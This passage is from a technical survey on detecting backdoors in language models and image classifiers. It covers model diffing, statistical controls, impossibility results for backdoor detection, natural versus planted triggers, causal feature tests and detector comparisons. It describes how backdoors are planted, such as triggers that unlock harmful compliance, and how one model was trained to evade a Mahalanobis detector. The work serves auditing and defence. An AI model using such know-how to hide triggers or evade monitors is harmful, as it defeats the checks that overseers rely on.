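*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a "method-level" false positive rate of 0% on ten fine-tuned models, compared with 40% to 60% for three other settings based on SAEs. But it counts a false positive when a method fails to find any feature that passes a causal test, which is normally called a miss. The 0% therefore measures sensitivity, not how many harmless features the method flags. A separate test under null conditions is more relevant. In that test, features stood out from the rest only when the models really differed. This suggests that the outliers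 aren't artefacts, but it doesn't show whether the differences are harmful.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to models of different designs. Such models differ in many harmless ways, and the paper recommends the method as a first step that needs follow-up with other methods.

### A set of controls for an audit

An auditor who compares a fine-tuned model with its original can combine four controls. Each one exposes a different harmless cause.

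| Control | What the auditor does | Harmless cause it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Repeats the search on copies of the model with random weights | Patterns in the text that need no training | Anything the model learned |
| Repeated SAE runs | Trains new dictionaries with other seeds | Features that depend on the seed | Harmless features that are stable |
| Harmless further training | Fine-tunes the original on similar harmless data and repeats the search | Changes that fine-tuning usually causes | Effects of the suspect model's own legitimate purpose |
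| Shuffled labels | Reassigns prompts to the two groups at random and repeats the search | Chance and the number of features searched | Any real difference between the groups, such as prompt length |

Harmless further training is the most informative of the four controls, because the other three can all give a clean result even when ordinary fine-tuning is the only cause of an outlier. It is also the most expensive, and it works only if it uses the same training method, a similar amount of data and the same conversation format as the original training. A mismatched training recipe caused false alarms in Khilar's test.

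If the auditor has the suspect model's training data, the best control is a model trained on the same prompts with answers known to be harmless, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did. Without the data, the auditor can't include an unknown trigger in the controls' training data, but can train several controls for the model's stated purpose. For a medical model, the auditor might train each control on a different collection of medical records, so that features for drug names also appear in the controls.

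Suppose a search finds 20 suspicious features in the suspect model, and the auditor repeats the search on 19 harmless fine-tunes. If three of the fine-tunes have at least 20 such features, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(19 + 1), or 20%, so the suspect model's count is not unusual. If none do, the p-value is 5%, the lowest possible with 19 controls. A p-value of 1% would require 99 controls, and even then a backdoor would still be unlikely if backdoors are rare.

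The reviewer, whether a person or a language model, should see features from the suspect and the controls in random order, without knowing which is which. The instructions can also name behaviours that the auditor has no reason to suspect. If a reviewer told to look for stolen passwords flags 12% of the features, and another told to look for hidden advertising also flags 12%, the flags may reflect the instructions more than the model.

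## Whether implanted features differ from natural ones

Controls can expose an implanted feature only if it differs measurably from the features that harmless training produces. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing guarantees such a difference. They studied image classifiers, in which an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to a small share of the training images and, in many attacks, changing those images' labels. They use "feature" to mean a property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears, rather than a direction in activation space.

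### The indistinguishability argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A trigger is a pattern that pushes a classifier towards a particular class when someone adds it to an image.
2. Ordinary training data contain patterns with the same effect.
3. An attacker can choose such a pattern as the trigger.
4. The same training set can therefore arise with or without an attack.
5. A detector that receives the same data in both cases must give the same answer.

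Therefore no detector can catch every backdoor and clear every clean dataset unless it assumes something about the clean data or the attack.

Two examples support step 2. Pasting a small tennis ball onto another picture can make classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, answer "tennis ball". Adding antlers to other images makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, more likely to answer "deer". Nobody had tampered with either dataset. An experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues supports step 3. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Collecting many photographs of cats in hats could have produced much the same data.

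Step 5 is hard to dispute. If the data are equally likely with and without an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1, and examining the data doesn't change the probability of an attack. The same is true for an auditor who has only the trained model, because training depends on the data, not on why anyone included them.

The examples are less conclusive. A picture with a tennis ball pasted onto it does contain a tennis ball, so the classifier's answer is not clearly wrong. The hats show only that some backdoors can pass for natural features of the data. Hundreds of identical red squares, for example, are unlikely to get into a photo collection by accident. But that judgement is itself an assumption about clean data, the kind the conclusion requires.

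Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their detector has more than most auditors would: all N training examples and exact knowledge of how clean data are distributed. About the attack it knows only that the distributions of poisoned and clean examples overlap by at most β. If |X| is the number of possible examples, keeping the error probability at or below α against every such attack requires

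N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) × ln(1/(2α)) )

For CIFAR-10-sized images, with α = 10% and β = 0.1%, N must exceed 10 to the power 3,697. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, about 60 examples satisfy the bound.

The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all |X| possible images, and the attacker draws only from a random fraction β of them, such as 0.1%. Each poisoned image then looks like a clean one, and only repeated images would reveal the attack. Repeats become likely after roughly √(β|X|) images.

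Real photographs are far from evenly spread, so the theorem describes a worst case. The bound also disappears when poisoned examples never occur in clean data (β = 0). Finding one such example is then enough to detect the poisoning, and if 1% of examples are poisoned, a sample of 500 contains at least one 99.3% of the time. A trigger made of invented words comes close to this case, but only for an auditor with the training data.

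### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes.

| Assumption | What the defence looks for | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples are separable in activation space | Clusters or outliers among activations | Clustering left one attack's success rate at 88%, the same as with no defence |
| The trigger is small | The smallest patch that changes the classifier's answer | A hat |
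| Poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones | Training examples that do not improve accuracy on the rest | Triggers added only to images that already have the target label |
| Clean features have many examples | Answers that a few poisoned examples could not change | Useful data features with few examples |

An auditor who uses Mahalanobis distance on a language model also assumes separability. This assumption can fail even if nobody tries to evade detection, as it did for two of the faulty rules that Llama learned in Johnston and colleagues' test. A designer who knows which test an auditor will use can also make an implant look ordinary on it.

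Relaxing a scanner's assumptions usually produces more false alarms. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) examined a TrojAI round in which the planted triggers were polygons of 85 to 3,200 pixels. When they let the ABS scanner search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

The assumption about accuracy fails when a trigger appears only on correctly labelled images, because the classifier still learns something true from those images. In one such case, a defence based on this assumption reduced the attack's success rate only from 51% to 26%.

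Defences that rely on clean features found in many training examples can offer a guarantee against poisoning. One method trains separate classifiers on different parts of the data and combines their answers, so each poisoned example affects only one classifier. However, classifiers also need features that appear in only a few examples, and splitting the data makes these harder to learn. Keeping the combined classifier accurate therefore limits the guarantee to a small number of poisoned examples.

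### The trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest data feature in the training set. The support of a data feature is the set of training examples that have it. Its output function, g(k), is the average output on examples with the feature when a model trains on exactly k other examples that have it. The output they use is the margin, which is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class. Strength is the change in output from one more example:

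s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose images with a trigger have an average margin of −3 when no training images contain the trigger, and of 5 when 400 do. The trigger's average strength over that range is 8/400, or 0.02 per image. Any effective backdoor has to raise the margin from low to high, so its trigger must have considerable strength at some point as trigger images are added. If another feature of the data were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker one in that case.

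To measure strength, they put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For each image they examined, they took the models that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many altered images each had trained on, and averaged the margin within each group. The average margin rose with that number for altered images but stayed flat for clean ones. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 altered images, and almost always between 215 and 285, so the experiment measured strength only within that range.

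An auditor does not know which images to group. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore fitted a linear model for each image z, in which a weight w(z, i) estimates how much training on image i changes the margin on z. The strength of a data feature is then approximately the average, over images z in its support, of

(average w(z, i) for i in the support) − (average w(z, i) for i outside it)

A backdoor should appear as a group of images that raise one another's margins unusually strongly. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases their total effect on one another's margins. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, and scores each image by how often it ends up in the final group.

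They tested the method on eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the training images. After they removed the highest-scoring images and retrained the model, the attacks succeeded 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, compared with 16% to 99% without a defence. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In some tests, most of the removed images were harmless. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, for example, removing the top 10% discards 5,000 images, of which at most 750 (15%) can be poisoned. That precision is acceptable for cleaning a training set, but too low to justify accusing someone of tampering.

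In one attack that poisoned 5% of the images, the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Each random half of the training set already contained about 1,250 poisoned images, probably enough to teach the backdoor fully, so one more made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC of the strength measure from 0.61 to 0.99. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, and an auditor would not know that.

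All eight training sets contained a backdoor, so the results give no false positive rate for clean ones. Pichler and colleagues observe that evaluations of almost all defences have the same gap.

### Natural backdoors

Early evidence from classifiers suggests that this false positive rate could be very high. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 triggers that nobody had planted in 56 normally trained models from public sources, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. In a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the tested reviews from positive to negative.

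Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability without mentioning its origin. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, a single transformation must send most inputs of some class to a chosen wrong class, and people must still see the original class. The count of 315 vulnerabilities depends on how large a change the search allows, but all 56 models had at least one, so probably more than 95% of similar models do too. Finding a working trigger with such a search could therefore raise the odds that a model was tampered with by only about 5%.

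Liu and colleagues had tried a year earlier to separate planted triggers from natural ones. They started from a trigger that a scanner had found to turn class V into class T. At one layer of the network, they looked for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when exchanged between images of V and T, also exchanged the classifier's answers. This gives a mask M₁, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron. A second mask, M₂, comes from the same comparison between images of V with and without the trigger. The test then calculates

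overlap = Σ min(M₁ᵢ, M₂ᵢ) / min(Σ M₁ᵢ, Σ M₂ᵢ)

and classes the trigger as natural if the overlap exceeds a threshold. For example, let M₁ be (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the overlap is 2/2, or 100%, so the trigger works through the same neurons that normally distinguish the classes. If M₂ is (0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1), the overlap is 0.5/2.5, or 20%.

On one set of TrojAI models, ABS alone flagged 254 of 276 backdoored models and 218 of 552 clean ones. Adding the symmetry test reduced those counts to 198 and 19, so the combined method missed 56 more backdoors, but the likelihood ratio of a flag rose from 2.3 to about 21. The symmetry test also improved results on models whose status the organisers kept secret, raising the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in one round.

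The test has its own assumption, that a planted trigger does not resemble the features that already distinguish the two classes. In one failure, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the classes were signs with red and white borders, so the test classified the trigger as natural. In another, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary change could turn one into the other, and the test classified a natural trigger as planted. The test measures a trigger's resemblance to the target class, which is only a clue to the trigger's origin. It would probably classify antlers as natural for "deer" and a hat as planted for "cat", even if the cats in hats came from ordinary photographs.

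### A mechanism shared by language-model backdoors

According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, many different backdoors in language models use the same internal mechanism. If most backdoors used it and few harmless behaviours did, auditors could learn to recognise it from known backdoors and then search for it in suspect models.

In the main experiment, researchers planted seven backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B. For three of the backdoors, they compared the backdoored model with its clean counterpart and listed the ten SAE features that differed most. Five features appeared in at least two of the lists. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so an average of about 0.005 features would appear in at least two of three random lists, and chance does not explain the overlap.

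They then suppressed each of the five features on triggered prompts. The table gives the reduction in the backdoor's success rate, in per cent. The top three rows show the backdoors used to find the features.

| Backdoor | 3459 | 25828 | 33881 | 40485 | 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Prints a fixed phrase | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Refuses without a password | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
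| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment (adapter) | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudges sentiment (weight edit) | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

Suppressing features was not expected to work on the password backdoor, because its trigger restores normal answers. In the other six rows, the most effective feature to suppress varies, and none works in all six. The results are more consistent with a small set of features, combined differently in different backdoors, than with one feature that controls every backdoor.

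The backdoors varied in behaviour, but the experimenters planted six of the seven using the same adapter-training recipe. They planted the seventh by editing weights directly, and it responded only weakly. Two of the three backdoors used to find the features also shared a training dataset, and the experimenters measured both on the same collection of mathematics problems. A feature had to appear in only two lists, so these similarities alone could have produced some of the overlap.

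The experiment also had no harmless conditional behaviour as a control, such as a model trained with the same recipe to answer in French after a keyword. The proposed explanation is that the features encode a "behavioral-mode switch". If so, they might also respond to ordinary instructions that switch a model's mode, such as a request for a poem or a reply in a fixed format.

The detection tests compared triggered prompts only with the same prompts without the trigger. Classifiers trained on one backdoor's features and applied to the others had average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 on six models. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch about 14% of triggered prompts at a 1% false positive rate. Harmless instructions that change a model's mode could raise that false positive rate, but nobody has measured by how much. *LLM Forensics*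 (2026) also points out that a feature can respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour.

Another backdoor did not use the shared features. The experimenters trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features consistently controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. An auditor would find such features in any competent language model.

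### Evidence from harmless backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, because most of their backdoors were harmless. They planted eight in Llama and Qwen models. Each trigger consisted of three rare words. The triggers switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other seven backdoors still worked.

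In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the backdoor that wrote "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors survived nearly every removal aimed at another type. Further training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had triggers of the same form and survived.

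They also measured how much each removal changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block on prompts with a given trigger. If dᵢ(c) is the change that removal i causes in component c, the distance between two removals is

Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|, summed over all components c

The more closely a removal resembled the one aimed directly at a backdoor, the less often that backdoor still worked, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear, because once a backdoor stops working for any reason, the model's activations on its trigger should resemble those after a direct removal.

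These results suggest that even harmless conditional behaviours can share internal mechanisms. If so, shared mechanisms would be poor evidence of malice, although testing this directly would require harmful and harmless backdoors in the same model.

Gaperon is a family of English–French models whose developers deliberately included harmless language-switching triggers in pretraining. Two studies of these models differ on how natural such a backdoor looks. According to Bouger and colleagues' summary, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads activated by the triggers largely overlap with those that normally encode the output language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of the 8B model, the signal from a nine-token Latin trigger runs at right angles to the natural direction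 for language. The last layer then turns that signal into a preference for French words.

The findings are compatible because the same heads can write in more than one direction. The detour distinguishes this implant from the natural feature for French, but auditors cannot use it as a general test, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other.

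### Feature, origin and consequences

The experiments on Qwen used dictionaries trained on unmodified models, so none of the features they identified was new. The backdoors changed the conditions under which existing features activate. In the 2027 example, a feature for Israel and a date in a prompt are both ordinary. Only the link between them is strange, and an auditor who examines features one at a time will not see it.

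Investigators cannot tell from a link alone, even a strange one, who made it or why. A false shortcut in the training data could accidentally link a year with a country, and a company could deliberately create a similar link for a product that its users understand. Evidence of the link's origin has to come from elsewhere, such as the training data, the model's history or, as with Bulut's reviewer, an account of what the fine-tuning was for.

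How much a feature's origin matters depends on the decision being made. Tao and colleagues compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit whether a programmer planted them or made a mistake. Someone protecting a system against a known trigger therefore needs to know what the trigger does, not where it came from. Liu and colleagues imply that origin does matter when deciding whether to trust a model at all. They would reject a model with a planted backdoor as malicious, but would use one with a natural backdoor cautiously and try to improve its training data.

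Implanted triggers may also be easier to remove than natural ones. Liu and colleagues tried to train the triggers out of five clean and five backdoored image classifiers. Afterwards, the smallest trigger their scanner could find had grown from 19 to 97 pixels on average in the backdoored models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy. Natural triggers may be harder to remove because they use the same differences that the classifier needs to tell its classes apart. With only five models in each group, this evidence is preliminary.

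## Causal tests and the combination of evidence

An auditor who cannot tell where a feature came from can still test what it does. The usual tests are ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to the activations, and steering, which adds more of the feature's direction to them. Either test may show that a feature that scored highly in a search has no effect on the behaviour in question.

### Accompanying a behaviour and producing it

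A feature can accompany a behaviour without producing it if both have the same cause. Suppose a model copies a number into two coordinates of its activations, and its output equals the second coordinate. Across ordinary prompts, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, because it always equals the second. But raising the first coordinate alone does not change the output, while raising the second by 1 raises the output by 1.

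Guo and colleagues proved that observed activations do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose an auditor has recorded activations and outputs on a set of prompts, and wants to predict the effect of an intervention that moves the activations by Δ. Let V be the space spanned by the differences between the recorded activations. If Δ points even partly outside V, the records are compatible with an effect of any size, positive or negative, so no correlation, significance test or probe calculated from them can determine even the sign of the effect.

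To prove this, let F be the function that turns activations into the output. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to V, and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the recorded activations. For every other recorded activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G gives the same output as F. But the intervention changes G by ζ · Δ more than it changes F. Since part of Δ lies outside V, the auditor can choose ζ to give ζ · Δ any value.

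For example, suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The output could be the first coordinate plus t times the second, for any t. Steering by 1 along the second coordinate would change the output by t, but the two prompts don't determine t.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the differences between their activations spanned at most ten dimensions. They found that a typical steering direction lay almost entirely outside that space. More prompts would cover more directions, but an auditor who has the model's weights can use the gradient ∇F, a more direct method. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as the activations move in any direction, and the average of Δ · ∇F over the prompts estimates the effect of a small intervention. This takes one backward pass per prompt.

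Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with one from a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how a feature and the answer's probability vary together across prompts. They removed single features from four models on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The table shows how often each method predicted the right direction of change, counting only removals that had an effect.

| Model | Gradient prediction | Probe prediction |
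|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below 50% partly because it uses only the last token's activations. It predicts zero effect for a feature that never fires on that token, and a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The gradient's estimates matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, but at five times a feature's highest observed activation, most were off by more than half.

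A probe can also be accurate while relying largely on features the model hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

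Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Sets of the same size flipped about 6% if they ranked high only for the probe, and 1% if chosen at random. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not indicate a general breakdown. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for features high on both lists, 8.5% for those high only for the probe, and 1.0% for random ones. The features that only the probe relied on therefore had some effect on the answers.

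The random sets are a weak control because they match the other sets only in number of features. Most features are inactive on any given token, so removing a few random ones has almost no effect, and here it barely changed the model's output probabilities. Equally active features would be a fairer comparison. In a test on 800 statements, removing the supposed deception features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, without improving accuracy. These features push the model towards answering "True", so it would be a mistake to call them deception features.

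### Features that recognise, carry or reflect a trigger

*LLM Forensics* applies both causal tests to the harmless backdoors in the Gaperon models. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained SAEs on the output of a layer's attention heads, on the output of its feed-forward block, and on the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have added so far.

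The researchers scored each feature by how well its firing separated 5,000 triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary training text. They included translation requests to rule out features that respond to any switch of language. They then removed the ten best features on 100 triggered prompts, and steered with each of them on the same prompts without the trigger. The table shows results for layer 15 of the 8B model, from SAEs trained on data enriched with triggered text. Each row uses a single SAE. The two attention rows share an SAE, and so do the two residual-stream rows.

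| Trigger | Where the SAE was trained | Best detection F1 | Target language before removal | Target language after removal | Target language when steered without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
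| German | Feed-forward | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

All of these SAEs contain an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features control the behaviour. The confidence intervals in *LLM Forensics* do not account for choosing the best of many runs, so luck could explain a fall from 94% to 90%, though not a rise from 1% to 89%.

The attention and feed-forward features detect the trigger. Removing them probably has little effect because earlier layers have already added the trigger's signal to the residual stream. An ablation with little effect therefore shows only that the model does not need this copy of the information. Removing the residual-stream features stops the language switch because they carry the signal to later layers.

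Other features reflect an output the model has already settled on. In layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but it fired mostly elsewhere, and the words it promoted were mostly common French ones. Gradient estimates ranked this feature and two others among the 20 most influential on most prompts. Yet steering with them produced French at most 3% of the time, and the rate of French was 71% before the researchers removed all three and 77% after. This may be because the gradient measured the effect on the next token, whereas the tests measured French in up to 64 tokens of text. Gradients can help researchers choose which features to steer or remove, but they cannot replace those tests.

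Steering can also fail when a feature contributes to the behaviour. The German residual-stream features were necessary for the switch but could not start it, perhaps because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. The result also depends on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary four times as large at the same place, steering produced French only 4% of the time, although removing the features still cut the rate from 89% to 28%.

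The researchers also trained SAEs on text without the triggers, as an auditor who did not know them would have to. Some features from these SAEs made the model write French or German more than 90% of the time. This is not evidence of a backdoor, because any model that can write French is likely to have a direction that makes it do so. Ablation would be more informative, but the SAEs with these features reproduced the activations so poorly that the backdoors mostly stopped working before anyone removed a feature. Even with better SAEs, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would never see the behaviour, so ablation would have nothing to stop.

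### The limits of steering

Strong steering can produce odd behaviour from harmless features. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature that fires on disclaimers such as "as an AI". Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At one steering strength, it often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead of giving a disclaimer, and at twice that strength the disclaimers disappeared. An auditor who had tried only the lower strength might have reported a hidden persona.

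In 2024, Anthropic steered a model with 29 features related to social bias and found a range of steering strengths that worked without damaging the model's abilities. The range ran from about −5 to 5 on Anthropic's scale and was similar for most of the features (*Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering A Case Study in Mitigating Social Biases*). Behaviour that appears only outside such a range may be a symptom of damage, which can be hard to see. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that some outputs passed standard checks for repetitive or overlong text even though their variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

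Random directions provide a basic control. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane. When both directions defining the plane were random, the method had little or no effect on five of six models. But in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, strong pushes along random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared features with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Suppressing three features together turned 7 of 72 completions into text full of placeholder words, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. These completions are not all independent, because the 72 come from one set of features and the 2,400 come from 50 directions with 48 completions each. With only 6 such completions among them, at most one of the 50 directions can have had a rate as high as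 the features' 9.7%. By the permutation formula, the p-value is at most (1 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 4%.

Passing this control shows that the effect depends on the direction of steering, not only on its strength. It does not make the feature suspicious. Harmless features often correspond to something the model uses and random directions rarely do, so a harmless feature could pass too. The auditor should therefore also steer with randomly chosen harmless features. Anthropic's stage-wise comparison used features from the control without a backdoor for this purpose, and steering with them did not produce "I HATE YOU".

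The steering strengths have to match too, and using the same multiplier for every feature does not ensure this. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary need less steering than isolated ones to produce the same effect. If a neighbour's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature's, adding 10 units of the feature also adds 6 along the neighbour, which adds to the effect when the neighbour promotes the same behaviour. An auditor can compare features at strengths that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, and should report results at several strengths.

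Suppose steering with a suspect feature produces insults in 12 of 100 completions, and three of 99 control features at matched strengths produce at least as many. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/(99 + 1), or 4%. If the auditor tests 20 shortlisted features, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, and a p-value that low is possible only with at least 399 control features.

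### How far trusted examples explain an output

Steering and ablation test a feature that the auditor has already found. The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which compares an input with trusted examples while the weights change slightly, needs no such feature. It has four steps:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set, and record the model's own answer to every reference and test input. The correct answers are not needed.
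2. Starting from the trained weights w\*, make a long series of small changes to the weights:

   wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) × [b∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w\*)] + √ε × random noise

L is the loss on a batch from the sampling set. The b term keeps the model good at trusted examples, and the γ term keeps the weights close to w\*.
3. After each change, measure the loss on the recorded answer to every reference and test input.
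4. Score each test input by the average correlation between its losses and those of the reference inputs. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

For example, suppose a reference input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 2 after four changes to the model's weights. A test input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 4 after the same changes has a correlation of 1 with the reference input. A test input with losses of 2, 3, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0, so the changes affect it differently from the reference input.

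The method should work on backdoors because a hidden backdoor must leave normal answers intact, so it has to use directions in weight space that hardly affect the loss on trusted examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. They ranked directions by how sensitive the loss on trusted examples was to them. The top 208 contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took the top 1,605 to reach 90% for images with the trigger.

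The table gives the AUROCs for the method and four other detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis++ rescales activations to equal length before measuring the Mahalanobis distance, TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and VAE measures how badly a small network copies the activations. In the tests with a simple trigger, a tag in the prompt made the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the job test, the model gave that answer if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The last row is for a model trained to keep its triggered activations close to normal ones.

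| Backdoor and number of training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Trusted-example method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
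| Job, Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

These results are strong, but every triggered input produced the same sentence. A filter that searched the output for "I HATE YOU" would have had an AUROC of 1, so the method may be responding to the odd answer rather than an odd mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested a model that answers "True" or "False" by one rule for Alice and another for Bob, and a variant of the method separated the two cases perfectly. However, the task was arithmetic, where Johnston and colleagues' distance-based detectors did almost as well. The disguised model was trained to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who targets it.

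The method is weaker when few training examples contain the trigger. In tests on image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used this measure:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best new method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With triggers in 0.1% of the images, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. A defence would score 0.63 if it cut attack success by 26 percentage points without losing accuracy. Part of the decline may come from the measure, because a defence can't reduce attack success by much when the attack seldom works. The language-model tests used much higher rates, with triggers in at least 20% of the training examples.

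The method also depends on its trusted examples being normal. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger, the AUROC in one test fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Speed is a greater obstacle, since each input takes about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that use activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast monitor on every input and using their method only to confirm its flags.

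Running the monitor on a million inputs, and the slow method only on the 1% it flags, would take about 61 hours on one processor. Running the slow method on all of them would take more than 3,300 hours. But the combined procedure cannot catch triggered inputs that the monitor doesn't flag. For the job backdoor, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.554 implies that, under the normal model, it would catch fewer than 2% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

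### Multiplying likelihood ratios

If two pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

Two flags that each have a likelihood ratio of 20 together raise the odds by a factor of 400 if they are independent both among harmless cases and among implanted ones. Two detectors that use the same activations will often make the same mistakes, in which case a second flag adds little.

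Suppose two scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, an implant raises both by the same amount, and their correlation is r in both groups. If both scores are equally extreme and each alone has a likelihood ratio of LR, the pair has a ratio of

LR^(2/(1 + r))

The exponent is the number of independent detectors the pair is equivalent to. At a correlation of 0.97 it is 1.015, so the second detector adds almost nothing.

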